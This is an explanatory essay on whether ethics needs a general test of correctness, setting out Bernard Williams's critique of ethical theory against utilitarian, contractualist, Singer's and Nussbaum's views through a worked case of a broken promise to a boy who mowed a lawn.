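# Does ethics need a general test of correctness? Bernard Williams's case for reflection from shared understanding

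## What would a general test of correctness in ethics be?

A general test of correctness in ethics is a single standard for judging whether any basic ethical belief or principle is right or wrong. Moral philosophers have proposed several. Utilitarians use total welfare, meaning how well off people are, taken together. Contractualists use agreement, and count a set of rules as sound if nobody could reasonably refuse to live under it. Other philosophers doubt that ethics has such a standard or needs one, and Bernard Williams (1929–2003) was among the most influential of them.

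Williams studied at Oxford, where one of his tutors was Richard Hare, who later developed an ambitious utilitarian theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he was always drawn to the ancient Greeks but never to Hare's way of doing philosophy. His fullest statement on ethics, *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), starts from Socrates' question of how one should live and examines how far philosophy can answer it. (Page numbers follow the 2006 Routledge edition.) In his introduction to Williams's work, *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2024), Thomas reports that Williams later conceded the book was difficult, and thinks it obscures how much Williams had to offer besides criticism.

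### Williams's definition of ethical theory

Williams defines an ethical theory as a theoretical account of the nature of ethical thought and practice (p. 72). The account must also either imply "a general test for the correctness of basic ethical beliefs and principles" or imply that there cannot be one.

The opening clause joins two subjects that mid-twentieth-century philosophers usually kept apart. They distinguished "ethical" theories, which contained claims about how to live, from "meta-ethical" theories about the status of those claims, such as whether they could be objective or count as knowledge. Williams thinks this separation fails because what someone takes ethical thought to be about affects which tests seem appropriate, and those tests affect the person's conclusions. A philosopher who thinks ethics is about welfare will test beliefs by looking at welfare, and will reach different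 conclusions from one who thinks it is about agreement.

"Implies" is weaker than "states", so a philosopher who describes the nature of moral thought without announcing a test still has a theory in this sense if a test follows from the description. "General" excludes a standard that covers only promises, for example, or only medicine. "Basic" matters because everybody checks some ethical beliefs against others without needing a theory. A woman who thinks she owes a colleague lunch on Friday can confirm it by recalling that she promised and that promises bind. A general test has to show whether the belief that promises bind is itself correct.

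Accounts of the first kind, on which there is a test, are positive theories. Those of the second kind are negative theories, though calling them theories seems odd at first. The most extreme negative view that Williams mentions is that holding an ethical position consists of choosing one and sticking to it. A. W. Moore, whose commentary accompanies the 2006 edition, explains that the definition covers both kinds because even this extreme view is meant to settle, on philosophical grounds, how people should think in ethics, though its answer is that they cannot really think much at all.

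Williams places himself outside both groups. He argues that one can have a firm account of what ethical thought is and still leave open whether there are tests for it (p. 74). In the version he defends, there may be tests in some cultural circumstances and not in others. He later describes circumstances that would suit an ethical theory, in which people must go on living together in one society, care more about reaching agreement than about expressing their different outlooks, and want principles they can state in public (p. 99). It is reasonable for these people to aim at a theory, but it does not follow that it is reasonable for everyone.

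Williams calls the resulting outlook a scepticism "that is more about philosophy than it is about ethics". He doubts that philosophy can do much to determine how people should think in ethics, whereas an ordinary ethical sceptic doubts that there is ethical knowledge, or anything for it to be knowledge of. He believes that people can think in ethics, and in all sorts of ways, unless their history and culture have made it impossible.

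Thomas notes that many of Williams's contemporaries admired his brilliance but regarded him as merely a critic of other people's views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of his answer was that his work looks negative only to someone who already assumes that serious ethical thought must take the form of moral theory. That reply is fair within limits, but it can't serve as an argument for his position, because his opponents dispute that serious ethical thought can do without theory.

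Williams declines to call his own view a theory, but this proves nothing, since he says that it does not matter much how one uses the expression, so long as one is clear. A reader may also object that "there are tests in some cultures and not in others" is itself a philosophical claim about ethical thought. It is, but it lets the answer for a particular society depend on facts about that society, whereas positive and negative theories both fix the answer beforehand.

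### Two tests and one broken promise

Of the positive theories, Williams gives most attention to utilitarianism and contractualism, and it helps to apply both to the same case. The philosopher Richard Brandt gave a suitable one in 1963 as an objection to act utilitarianism, which judges each act separately by its own results. Bales (1973) quotes it in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, the Polish version of an article first published in English. A householder has hired a boy to mow the lawn, and the boy finishes and asks for the money. Should he get it only if the householder can think of no better use for it?

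In a more detailed version of the case, the householder has promised twenty pounds and has just learned that five strangers nearby have nothing to eat today. The money would feed them all. She has no other money and cannot get any before tomorrow.

Act utilitarianism is the most direct form of the utilitarian test. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) defines an act as right if and only if nothing else the agent could have done would have produced more overall well-being. Overall well-being is the total well-being of all creatures capable of it, wherever and whenever they live. To apply the test, one lists the available acts, considers the world that would result from each, and ranks those worlds by overall well-being. If a single world comes first, the act that leads to it is obligatory and every other act is wrong. If several tie for first, the agent may choose any of the acts that lead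 to them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pay would add 10 units to the boy's well-being and a meal would add 4 to each of the five strangers'. Breaking the promise would reduce well-being by 6 units in all, counting the boy's anger and his neighbours' loss of trust. If she pays him, the total is 10. If she feeds the strangers, it is 5 × 4 − 6 = 14, so she must break her promise. If breaking it reduced well-being by 10 instead, the totals would be equal and either act would be right. If the reduction were 12, she would have to pay the boy. Breaking the promise matters only through its effects on people's well-being and has no weight in itself.

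Utilitarians need not all accept this verdict. As Williams rightly recognises, utilitarianism is a family of views, some of which assess rules or institutions by their effects on welfare and judge individual acts by the rules. Bales sketches how a rule utilitarian would deal with the boy. A rule that let people break their agreements whenever they could find a better use for the money would soon put an end to agreements, which are very useful. Welfare is still all that ultimately counts, but a rule of honouring agreements does more good in the long run, so the householder should pay.

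Contractualism instead starts from a set of possible rules and the objections that people could reasonably make to them, and it involves no sum. In the formula Williams quotes from a 1982 essay by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if, in the circumstances, it would be contrary to any system of rules for regulating behaviour in general "which no-one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement".

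In the lawn case, anyone who works first and collects afterwards would plausibly have a strong objection to a system of rules that lets people withhold promised pay whenever the money would do more good elsewhere, because a promise of payment would then give no assurance. The strangers can object to a stricter system because it leaves them hungry tonight, but whether they can reasonably reject it on that ground depends on its other rules. Their objection is much weaker if the system also requires people with money to spare to feed the hungry. The formula would then plausibly imply that the householder acts wrongly if she gives the boy's money away. If the strangers would die without it, though, they could reasonably reject any system that made no exception for emergencies, and the verdict would probably change.

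A contractualist who weighed those objections differently would reach another conclusion, and the formula does not fix the weights. A smaller problem is that "any system" is ambiguous. Two systems might both survive every reasonable objection, one permitting the broken promise and the other forbidding it. The act is then wrong if "any system" means at least one, but the formula does not make it wrong if the phrase means every one. The formula is also only half a test, since it gives a sufficient condition for an act to be wrong but leaves open whether acts can be wrong for other reasons. Eggleston's "if and only if" rules that out.

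The theories also differ over who counts from the start. Williams points out that contractualism is primarily about people to whom one could try to justify oneself, and includes small children and animals by extension. If the boy is young enough, a trustee may have to speak for him. Under utilitarianism, every creature that can suffer counts from the start, and it doesn't matter whose job it was to help. If the householder can feed the strangers, their hunger is her concern, and only her time and strength limit what else might be.

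Still, contractual and utilitarian tests do not always give different results. If the parties to a contract are choosing a whole set of principles, they could choose utilitarian ones. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would choose the principles that maximise average utility.

Most people will feel, before applying any test, that the boy should have his money. Philosophers now call such a judgement an intuition, meaning an assured ethical judgement about a case or a principle that the person has not inferred from a theory. Williams describes intuitions as spontaneous and moderately reflective. Earlier philosophers used the word for a faculty that they believed grasped ethical truths much as the mind grasps mathematical ones, which made a further test unnecessary. Williams regards the idea of such a faculty as dead, mainly because it explained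 nothing, since it amounted to the claim that people know these truths but that there is no way in which they know them.

The newer sense of "intuition" comes partly from linguistics, where a native speaker's feel for what is correct in the language is evidence for a theory of its grammar. Williams thinks the comparison is weak on the point that matters most here, which is how to handle disagreement. When two speakers' intuitions conflict, a linguist can record two dialects without choosing between them. But if one person is sure that the boy must be paid and another is sure that the strangers must be fed, an ethical theorist wants a compelling reason to accept one intuition over the other, and a general test is supposed to provide it.

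### Four things that are not general tests

A decision procedure is a method that people can state and follow to reach a verdict or to settle a conflict between principles. Much criticism of utilitarianism has assumed that the theory must supply one. One objection is that a bystander who stops to compare the consequences of helping a drowning man and not helping him has in effect chosen not to help. Another is that calculating is itself an act, so a consistent utilitarian would have to calculate whether to calculate, and before that whether to make that calculation, and so on without end.

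Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that objections of this sort confuse a decision procedure with an account of right-making characteristics, now usually called a criterion of rightness. A criterion states what makes an act right, whether or not anyone should think about it when deciding. Maximising well-being might be what makes acts right even if trying to work out which act does so is a hopeless way to decide. Bales was right that this popular family of arguments against act utilitarianism fails, though he did not claim to have shown that the theory is true.

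Utilitarians often use the distinction. They can treat promise-keeping as a rule of thumb that usually does good, even though on their view it has no bearing on whether a particular act is right. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure in which rules predominate. Two-level utilitarians calculate consequences only in moments of detached reflection.

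The distinction between a criterion of correctness and a decision procedure also affects how one should read Williams. In 1981, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, he denied that there could be an ethical theory in the sense of a structure which, with some facts added, "will yield a decision procedure for moral reasoning". A utilitarian could agree with that and keep the criterion. Williams's 1985 definition is harder to evade because it concerns a test of correctness rather than a procedure. But on pages 100 and 101 he still writes that the demand for a method of resolving conflicts leads to ethical theory "in the fullest sense". Where his argument is directed at that demand, it does not affect a utilitarian of Bales's sort.

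A criterion of rightness states what makes acts right, whereas a general test gives us a way to check our beliefs about which acts are right. Bales goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious. "Loved by all the gods" may then pick out the pious acts without a single mistake, which would make it an excellent test, but it is a false criterion because the gods' love isn't what makes the acts pious. Conversely, "Right acts are those that have the property of rightness" is true, and Bales allows that it identifies, in a dull way, what makes acts right, but nobody could use it to check a belief. A philosopher might also hold that several different things make acts right, such as keeping faith and relieving hunger, and that they have no common measure, so only judgement can decide when they conflict. That is a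 view about what makes acts right, but it offers no general test.

A universal rule such as "Everyone must always keep promises" applies to all people at all times, but it doesn't cover cruelty or cowardice, and it is itself one of the principles that a general test would be used to assess. Some philosophers have more confidence in a formal demand for universality, which Williams calls the "enough is enough" principle: if a consideration really is a sufficient reason for an action in one case, it is sufficient in another. He accepts the principle but thinks that very little follows from it. Suppose the householder regularly pays adults what she promised and cheats children. She is inconsistent if she gives "I promised" as her whole reason for paying the adults. But she can become consistent without paying the boy, by changing her stated reason to "I promised an adult".

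Williams accepts local checks on ethical positions. At the start of his fifth chapter, he exempts from his criticism arguments that draw out the consequences of an ethical position or show that it is incoherent. He thinks the most powerful criticism of ethical attitudes has always been to show that they rest on myths about what people are like. If the householder cheats children because she believes that they do not mind, someone can correct her with a fact about children. A consistency check is more limited, because it can show that two of her beliefs conflict but not which one she should give up. Williams acknowledges the idea that such checks, applied thoroughly enough, might amount to an ethical theory. He needs that idea to be wrong, because otherwise the methods he accepts would produce the kind of theory he rejects.

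### Where the two sides disagree

Williams and the defenders of a general test both want people to reflect on their ethical beliefs, but they disagree about what reflection requires. On one view, a person who criticises a basic ethical belief without a standard that covers all such beliefs is only setting one prejudice against another. Williams answers on page 112 that theory and prejudice "are not the only possibilities for an intelligent agent". People can question some of their beliefs while holding others fixed, and can draw on whatever understanding they share with those they are arguing with.

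So a test could exist even if reflection doesn't need one. Williams can accept that a test exists for certain societies, since his own position allows for it. Utilitarians and contractualists therefore gain little by showing that a test is useful, or that it gives a welcome verdict about the boy and his twenty pounds. They have to show that someone who reflects carefully without a test is missing something she could get in no other way.

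## Why might ethical reflection need such a test?

Defenders of a general test make four separate arguments, so answering one does not answer the others. They say that a person who reflects without a test cannot settle clashes between her intuitions or tell which of them to trust. They add that her beliefs form no system, and that she will find it easy to excuse herself when she behaves badly.

### Choosing between intuitions

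One neighbour is sure that the householder must pay the boy, and another is sure that she must feed the five strangers. Both have thought about it and have the facts right. If they have no standard beyond their intuitions, they can only repeat themselves until one gives way, possibly just out of politeness.

A general test is meant to settle the matter, and Williams asks how any theory could have the authority to do that (p. 99). The theorist has to start from ethical beliefs too. Suppose a utilitarian tells the first neighbour that five meals add up to more well-being than the boy's pay. She has a reason to change her mind only if she already thinks that total well-being decides such matters, and her certainty about the boy suggests that she doesn't. Williams allows that a theory could have that authority among people who want agreement above all, but its defenders have to justify its authority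 to everyone else.

Williams also denies that people need a theory to resolve a conflict. Some philosophers work with several principles and, beyond a certain point, settle clashes between them by judging the particular case. Many theorists think reason requires more, but Williams suspects they confuse rationality with a desire to state everything explicitly. He says people compare jobs, holidays and companions and reach conclusions they regard as rational without using a single measure. When the book came out, a reviewer in the London Review of Books objected that this takes people's experience at face value. The reviewer argued that people may be using a single measure without knowing it, and that it would be enough if somebody else could state it.

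That is a fair point, but a measure that nobody has yet stated doesn't help the two neighbours, who for all they know have different ones. Williams's appeal to judgement also has a gap. It works well enough for a conflict inside one person, but when two people exercise judgement and disagree, the householder, who has only twenty pounds, can't act on both verdicts.

### Where intuitions come from

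An intuition that everybody shares may still be worthless if people would have had it whether or not it was correct. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer (2005) argues that many common intuitions are like this. He is defending utilitarianism against a common kind of objection. A critic imagines a sheriff who frames an innocent man to stop a mob from lynching half a dozen others, says this is plainly wrong, and concludes that a theory which permits it must be false. Singer asks why the critic's intuition should be enough to refute a theory.

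He starts with the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said this was wrong. They cited inbreeding or harm to the pair until they remembered that the story ruled out both, and many ended up saying that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt concluded from a range of such evidence that people typically make moral judgements first and find reasons for them afterwards.

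Singer then discusses a long-debated puzzle. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think one should throw a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one. Most also think one should not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it, although again one person dies and five live. The fact that pushing the stranger uses him as a means does not seem to explain the difference, because most people approve of sending the trolley round a loop where his body will stop it, which also uses him as a means.

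Joshua Greene, then at Princeton, tried to explain the two reactions without asking whether they were justified. He and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged such cases. Areas associated with emotion were more active when the killing was up close, as on the footbridge. The minority who approved of killing up close to reduce the total harm took longer to answer and had more activity in areas associated with cognition. Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history people lived in small groups and could kill only by hitting, pushing or strangling, so we have inherited a strong reaction to pushing someone to their death but none to killing them by flipping a switch. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago.

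He calls Greene's results preliminary, and *Fresh Air?*, a paper on his argument, reports that further research has since led to slight revisions. He also accepts that no such finding can prove a moral view by itself. But he claims that we now have grounds for respecting our intuitions less and relying more on reasoned judgements, such as that one death is a lesser tragedy than five. From that judgement, he concludes that one should push the stranger.

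Williams could accept much of this. He thinks that explaining a practice or sentiment is often a way of criticising it, because people find out that it isn't what they took it to be (p. 112). Someone who learns that her horror at the footbridge case is mostly horror at shoving may stop trusting it without needing a general test. Singer also needs the beliefs that remain after such criticism to support utilitarianism.

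Singer knows that opponents will call his own starting point an intuition. He answers that it would be a different sort of intuition, because evolution gives no reason to expect concern for human beings merely as such. Natural selection works on genes, individuals and perhaps small groups, and a whole species is too large a unit. He says it may be closer to the truth to call his starting point a rational intuition. This is the weakest part of his case. He himself traces the sense of fairness back to monkeys that pick parasites off one another and turn on cheats, and the thought that nobody counts for more than anybody else could have the same origin. It is also hard to believe that our horror of death, without which five deaths would not seem worse than one, owes nothing to evolution. If an evolutionary origin discredits an intuition, Singer's own are at risk too, and if it discredits only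 some, he will need ethical judgement to say which.

### Utilitarianism's own intuitions

Even if his comparison is correct, utilitarianism doesn't follow without another premise, because five deaths can be worse than one without it being permissible to kill the one. Williams identifies that premise on page 105, where he argues that utilitarianism rests on two ethical intuitions.

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who wrote *The Methods of Ethics*, acknowledged one of them. He thought that from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than any other's, and that a rational being must aim at good generally. The other is that there are no further basic ethical considerations. The neighbour who takes the boy's side could agree with Sidgwick about everyone's good and still think that promises also count. She rejects only the second, and her disagreement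 with the utilitarian about it is an ethical one.

Hare hoped to derive utilitarianism from the meaning of moral words and an account of what it is to know another person's situation. Suppose a bystander sees a man trapped in a fire. On Hare's account, she fully knows what it is like for him, and how much he wants help, only if she now has an equally strong preference for being helped if she were in his place. Moral thinking then consists of weighing the preferences she has taken on along with her own. Williams replies that a cruel bystander understands the man's terror in much the same way as a kind one (p. 91), which is how cruelty differs from mere indifference. Yet the cruel bystander has no wish to help, not even an outweighed one. So a person can have the knowledge without the concern, and anyone who builds ethics on the concern has started from something already ethical.

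A utilitarian might instead defend the "nothing else counts" premise as good theoretical practice, because a theory should assume as little as possible and one basic consideration is fewer than several. Williams answers that the most economical explanation may not come from the shortest list of assumptions (pp. 105–106). Empiricist philosophers assumed that the mind is empty before experience, which is about as little as one can assume about its contents, but they then needed elaborate and implausible accounts of how people learn. Williams compares utilitarians to travellers with very little luggage, which is an advantage only if they have enough for the journey.

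### Sidgwick's system

Whether simplicity is a virtue in an ethical theory depends on what the theory is for. Sidgwick wanted to put the morality of common sense into a scientific form, which is an attractive aim. Common-sense morality includes rules about keeping promises and helping people in need, with a great many exceptions to both. People pick these up piecemeal and would find it hard to say how they fit together. If a single principle lay beneath them, we could use it to explain why promises usually bind but give way in an emergency, and to work out what to do in situations no rule yet covers. Sidgwick also asked on what principles we are to systematise human activities if we don't take universal happiness as their common end.

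Williams finds Sidgwick's question revealing because it takes the need for some systematising principle for granted (p. 106). Physicists value a simple theory partly because it explains many observations at once. It is less clear what an ethical theory would explain. Singer, a utilitarian, calls the comparison with science "fundamentally misconceived". He says that an ethical theory answers the question of what we ought to do, and that it might be the best available even if it contradicted all our intuitions. But if he is right, utilitarians can't use the example of science to justify preferring a simple ethical theory, and would need an ethical reason instead. A householder who believes that both her promise and the strangers' hunger matter has no reason to give up either belief just to make her ethics simpler.

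A better argument is that a system could help with new cases, since this doesn't rest on any comparison with science. But it assumes that the system will give good answers in those cases, and people can judge that only by looking at the answers.

### A test that people should seldom use

Sidgwick did not want to replace everyday morality with calculation. Critics had long complained that utilitarians would stifle affection and spontaneity for the sake of the universal good, a charge Williams blames mainly on the "ferociously rational" William Godwin. Sidgwick replied that which motives do the most good is an empirical question, and that thinking about the greatest good may not be one of them. People who love their own children specially, stand by their friends and tell the truth without asking what it will achieve may produce more happiness than people who calculate. If so, utilitarians should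 approve of those dispositions, even in people who are not thinking like utilitarians. Philosophers call this view indirect utilitarianism.

Hare's version has two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they learned as children. These are more than rules of thumb, because people break them only with "the greatest repugnance" and are indignant when others do. At the critical level, people work out what would be best, giving weight to everyone's preferences. Most of the time they should stay at the intuitive level, because in everyday life they are in no position to do the elaborate calculations and would probably get them wrong, above all by favouring themselves. People can reach this conclusion by thinking critically, so a utilitarian has utilitarian grounds for relying mostly on the simple principles. The householder pays the boy because she promised, and would be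 ashamed not to. Later she may reflect that people with consciences like hers do more good than people without them.

Williams asks who is to do the critical thinking. For Sidgwick, he says, it was a class of enlightened theorists who could handle the utilitarian justification, while everyone else simply had the dispositions (p. 108). Williams calls this "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residence of a colonial governor.

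The invented figures for the lawn case show why secrecy matters. In one version, breaking the promise reduced well-being by 12 units, so feeding the strangers came to 20 − 12 = 8 and paying the boy came to 10. Suppose that 9 of those 12 units came from the neighbours losing trust in the householder. If she tells the boy that she has been robbed, and everyone believes her, the neighbours go on trusting her and feeding the strangers comes to 20 − 3 = 17. On these figures, breaking the promise is wrong if she does it openly but right if she can hide it. She can't recommend it publicly, though, because neighbours who heard her advice would stop relying on promises.

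Sidgwick drew the general conclusion himself. It may be right to do in secret, or to recommend in private, what it would be wrong to advocate openly. He expected most people to find this shocking and thought it best that they should. It seemed to follow that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric". (He said so in print.)

Williams objects to Government House utilitarianism partly on political grounds. Many people, not only liberals, hope for a society whose ethical institutions do not depend on its members misunderstanding how those institutions work. Government House utilitarians give that hope no weight of its own. But Williams grants them a kind of realism, because they at least tried to find a place for their theory in an actual society.

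Hare moves the division inside each person, who theorises in what the eighteenth-century moralist Bishop Butler called a "cool hour" and lives by their dispositions the rest of the time. Williams thinks this is no better (pp. 108–110). In the cool hour, the householder regards her attachment to her word as a device for producing good results. When she acts on it, she values keeping promises for its own sake, and the device works only because she does. Williams calls this mismatch a "deeply uneasy gap or dislocation" between the spirit of the theory and the spirit of what it justifies. A person cannot alternate between a real commitment and an alien view of that commitment. When keeping her promise becomes costly, the householder has to make herself forget what she concluded in the cool hour, and this forgetting keeps theory apart from practice as class barriers did for Sidgwick.

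Williams also doubts that a person can assess all her dispositions at once in a "cool hour" of detached reflection. Theorising is part of her life, and while she does it she still relies on some of those dispositions to see what matters.

### What a utilitarian can answer

On secrecy, Singer borrows Sidgwick's distinction between the usefulness of an act and the usefulness of praising it. He thinks it would be right to push the stranger off the footbridge, but that we may not want to praise people who are capable of it, because they might also push strangers when doing so would kill more people than it saved. He says this openly in an academic journal, so the gap between what is right and what one should encourage need not be secret. A utilitarian can add that secret exemptions for an elite are dangerous, since secrets get out and people allowed to exempt themselves do so too often. She will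 therefore nearly always have reason to favour openness. But she cannot say that openness matters apart from its results, so her position will not satisfy readers who think it does.

As for the dislocation, people often value for its own sake something that they also know to be useful. A man who takes up hill-walking on his doctor's advice may come to love the hills, and remembering the advice doesn't lessen his enjoyment. The two reasons conflict only if walking stops being good for him, perhaps because his knees begin to fail. The householder faces such a conflict only when she believes that breaking her word would do more good, and if Hare is right about bias, she should seldom trust that belief. Williams offers no psychological evidence about how often thoughtful people would feel the strain. Nor does the strain show that utilitarianism is false. Bales distinguishes a criterion of rightness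 from a decision procedure, so what makes acts right may be something that people gain little from dwelling on.

This defence weakens the utilitarians' claim that a person who reflects needs their test, because indirect utilitarians advise her not to use it most of the time. They can still say that she needs it occasionally, to decide which dispositions to encourage in her children or which rules are no longer useful. That claim is more modest and more believable, but it still depends on the premise that only welfare counts, which the dispute about two levels does not support.

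### Half-baked theories and good excuses

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends theory on practical grounds in *Why Practice Needs Ethical Theory* (2000), which opens with Kant's remark that innocence is a glorious thing but does not keep very well. In *Literature and Ethical Theory*, Nussbaum (2003) argues that people already think with half-baked theories, which they pick up from economics, astrology, religion and patriarchal convention, and that these theories would remain if philosophers withdrew. She argues that showing what is wrong with a crude theory requires stating a better one, and she doubts that an elegant reading of a Henry James novel would be well received at the World Bank without some theoretical commentary.

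Nussbaum also thinks that people of basically good character make excuses when their own interests are at stake, and that a theory can help them by making their better thoughts explicit. A man who has spelled out what equal treatment means will find it harder to persuade himself that he is treating women as equals when he asks them for sexual favours at work. A good theory also explains how people go wrong, so that they know what to watch for in themselves. It makes them apply their ideas to areas they have neglected, as when someone who believes in human dignity has to ask what she owes to foreigners. Even the odd vocabulary of theory is useful, because our own judgements feel so natural that we rarely examine them, and an unfamiliar phrase such as Kant's "kingdom of ends" can make us look again. Nussbaum concedes that theory will do little for people who are thoroughly corrupt.

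This is the argument that Williams most needs to answer, because it doesn't assume that being rational means having a system. Its weakness is that people can use a theory to make excuses too. Hare wanted them to avoid critical thinking in everyday life because they would bend the results in their own favour. A householder who simply disliked the boy could use the hunger of five strangers as an excuse.

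Nussbaum also defends something less than a general test. The theory she prefers, which comes from Aristotle, has several ultimate values with no common measure and leaves a great deal to the perception of particular situations. Someone could use such a theory to catch herself making excuses without having a single standard for all basic ethical beliefs. So the argument supports stating one's principles and connecting them, but a utilitarian or contractualist who wants to rely on it still has to show why ethical reflection needs more than that.

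### Who has to justify what, and to whom

In *Whence the Demand for Ethical Theory?*, Cueni and Queloz (2021) accept that people sometimes have a practical need for stated principles, and ask who has it and when. They use "the Demand" to mean the pressure to turn values into explicit, consistent principles that one can justify in argument.

They trace it to an imagined situation. People with different values who live together get in each other's way and need to settle their conflicts without violence. Drawing lots might settle them. But someone has to enforce the result, and enforcement breeds resentment unless people can tell authority from mere force. In a small community they may accept a decision because they know and trust the person who made it. In a large one most of them have never met her, and in a modern one few will accept that her power comes from God. They need another way to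 assure themselves that she decided reasonably and impartially. If she works from principles she can state, applies them consistently and defends them in public, people who don't know her can check how she decided.

Cueni and Queloz offer this story as an outline, not as evidence about how any society developed. It is useful because it raises the questions of who must decide and justify, which cases they must be able to decide, and to whom the justification must make sense, which apply to any call for theory. In its strongest form, the demand is that everyone be able to decide any conceivable case, consistently with every other conceivable case, in terms that make sense to anyone. Meeting it would require something very like utilitarianism or Kant's ethics, because people could not rely on concepts peculiar to their own society or on anything their neighbours happen to agree about. The story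 supports a much weaker demand, that people in public authority decide the cases that actually arise, consistently with past ones, in terms that make sense to members of their own community.

If the twenty pounds belonged to a town council, the officer in charge of it would need more than a feeling of certainty that the boy should have it. She would have to explain why the council pays its workers before it feeds the hungry, and next month she would have to treat another worker the same way. Nobody would expect her to have a view on every imaginable conflict between wages and hunger, or to convince people who have never heard of a contract. Cueni and Queloz point out that even the United States Supreme Court decides only the cases that reach it, tries to settle as few future cases as it can, and answers to the citizens of one country.

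Williams was more sympathetic to theory in "Conflicts of Values", an essay from his 1981 collection *Moral Luck*, than in most of the 1985 book. In the passages that Cueni and Queloz quote, he says that agencies acting in a "public, large and impersonal forum" need an order they can explain, so that people can hold them to account. In private life, he thought, people have to keep conflicting and unsystematic values if their lives are to have any density or conviction. He thought that nobody could have a worthwhile life without feeling more than she can put into words and understanding more than she can explain. Williams wanted an equilibrium between private and public that people would have to reach in practice, whereas Rawls hoped to bring moral convictions and theory into equilibrium.

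Nussbaum had teased Bernard Williams for supposing that, without theory, we would be left with people like him. Cueni and Queloz reply that there is plenty of room between a complete theory and bare intuition. Someone who opposes unnecessary suffering cannot consistently endorse industrial meat production, and seeing this takes careful thought but no theory. People who want to change the law need more. Campaigners may have to explain why protecting the environment should override short-term economic interests, and they have to be more explicit and systematic the closer they come to public power. In private life, the same habits tend to oversimplify experience, so adopting them involves a trade-off.

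This account answers the claim that everyone who reflects needs a general test well. It doesn't refute a utilitarian who claims only to know what makes acts right, since a standard could exist that nobody had any practical need for. It is less convincing when decisions affect people outside the community. Officials' decisions can affect foreigners, who are among the people Nussbaum thinks we neglect. If officials owe them a justification too, it has to make sense to people who share fewer and fewer of the officials' concepts, which brings the demand closer to its strong form again.

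The line between public and private isn't sharp either. Neither the boy nor the householder holds public office, but if she keeps back his money, he is entitled to ask why, much as a citizen may ask a council. He can reasonably expect a reason that makes sense to him, though it need not make sense to everybody.

Cueni and Queloz leave open how far private conviction should give way to public standards. They regard this as itself an ethical and political question, which people should settle by living reflectively rather than by consulting a theory. A defender of general tests will ask what standard people should use to settle it. On Cueni and Queloz's view, the only available answer is that they must use the ethical beliefs they already have.

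## Must every ethical practice have a reason behind it?

When a person settles an ethical question with beliefs she already has, someone will eventually ask what those beliefs rest on. If she can't say, a defender of general tests will call them prejudices. The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke wrote in *No Innate Practical Principles*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, that there is no moral rule "whereof a man may not justly demand a reason".

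Locke argued that nobody is born knowing moral rules. He thought only someone without common sense would ask why the same thing can't both be and not be, because anyone who understands the words can see that it can't. The rule that one should do as one would be done by is, for Locke, the foundation of all social virtue. Yet someone who understood it but had never heard it before could reasonably ask why, and whoever proposed it would owe him an answer. Locke inferred that the truth of moral rules depends on something prior, from which people must deduce them.

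Locke's next example is the rule that people must keep their word. Asked why, a Christian will answer that God requires it and has the power of eternal life and death. A follower of Thomas Hobbes will say that the public requires it and that the state will punish those who don't. An ancient philosopher would have said that breaking one's word is dishonest and beneath human dignity. All three accept the rule, but their different reasons matter when nobody is watching. A Hobbist who is sure of escaping punishment has no reason left to pay the boy who mowed her lawn, whereas a Christian still has one because she believes God sees what she does. Locke also mentions robbers who keep faith with one another because their gang could not hold together otherwise, but who plunder the next honest man they meet. People's reason for a practice can determine how far they extend it, so it is sensible to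 ask what the reason is.

### From rules to ways of reasoning

Williams quotes Locke's maxim on page 112 and objects to only one way of understanding it. His example is the distinction that many people draw between killing an early fetus and killing a newborn child. Many others, Catholics in particular, regard both as evil. A very few regard both as permissible, and Williams says that in the modern world these are mostly enthusiasts for ethical theory, along with some tough administrators in overcrowded countries. But people also draw the distinction outside arguments about abortion. Most women do not put an early miscarriage on a level with a stillbirth or with losing a baby in its first days.

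For many people, then, the difference between a fetus and a newborn is a reason to treat the two differently. Someone may ask why they count that difference as a reason at all. Locke was writing about rules, but this question is about a practice of reason-giving, a settled habit of counting a certain kind of fact as a reason for or against doing something. Williams's argument about where the question leads has seven steps, though he does not number them.

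1. People may justly demand a reason for any moral rule.
2. They may also demand a reason for any practice of reason-giving, such as counting the difference between a fetus and a newborn as relevant to killing.
3. Any answer appeals to a further practice of reason-giving, and they may demand a reason for that one too.
4. This can't go on for ever, so the chain ends in at least one practice that has no further reason.
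5. If people must accept one such practice, nothing so far shows why they should not accept several.
6. In any case, reason-giving does not form chains of this kind, in science or anywhere else.
7. So the demand for reasons does not by itself lead to an ethical theory.

In the linear model, justification is a chain in which each reason rests on a further reason until the chain ends. Williams rejects this model, but he first explains why it draws people towards theory. The more general the question, the fewer the possible answers. Someone asked why birth should make a moral difference to killing may reply that a newborn's death causes more grief, or that nobody could agree to live under rules that let parents kill their children. These replies are about welfare and agreement, the ideas from which utilitarians and contractualists build their theories.

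Williams does not discuss chains of reasons that are endless or circular. Most philosophers would agree that neither would help, because nobody can produce an endless series of reasons, and on the linear model a reason that depends on its own conclusion supports nothing. A theorist's last principle may also fail to justify itself. Williams points out in an endnote that if utilitarians judge their practice of appealing to welfare by its effects on welfare, they may find that people do better without it, as Sidgwick thought they often would.

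If the chain does end in something unsupported, some theorists conclude that we should have as few unsupported practices as we can, and preferably one, because such practices are irrational. Williams expects others not to draw this conclusion. They may ask what is wrong with stopping at several practices if the chain has to stop at something unsupported anyway. He adds that once we know we can't justify everything, justifying as much as possible need not be the next best thing, just as a man who can't jump the whole width of a stream gains nothing by jumping most of it.

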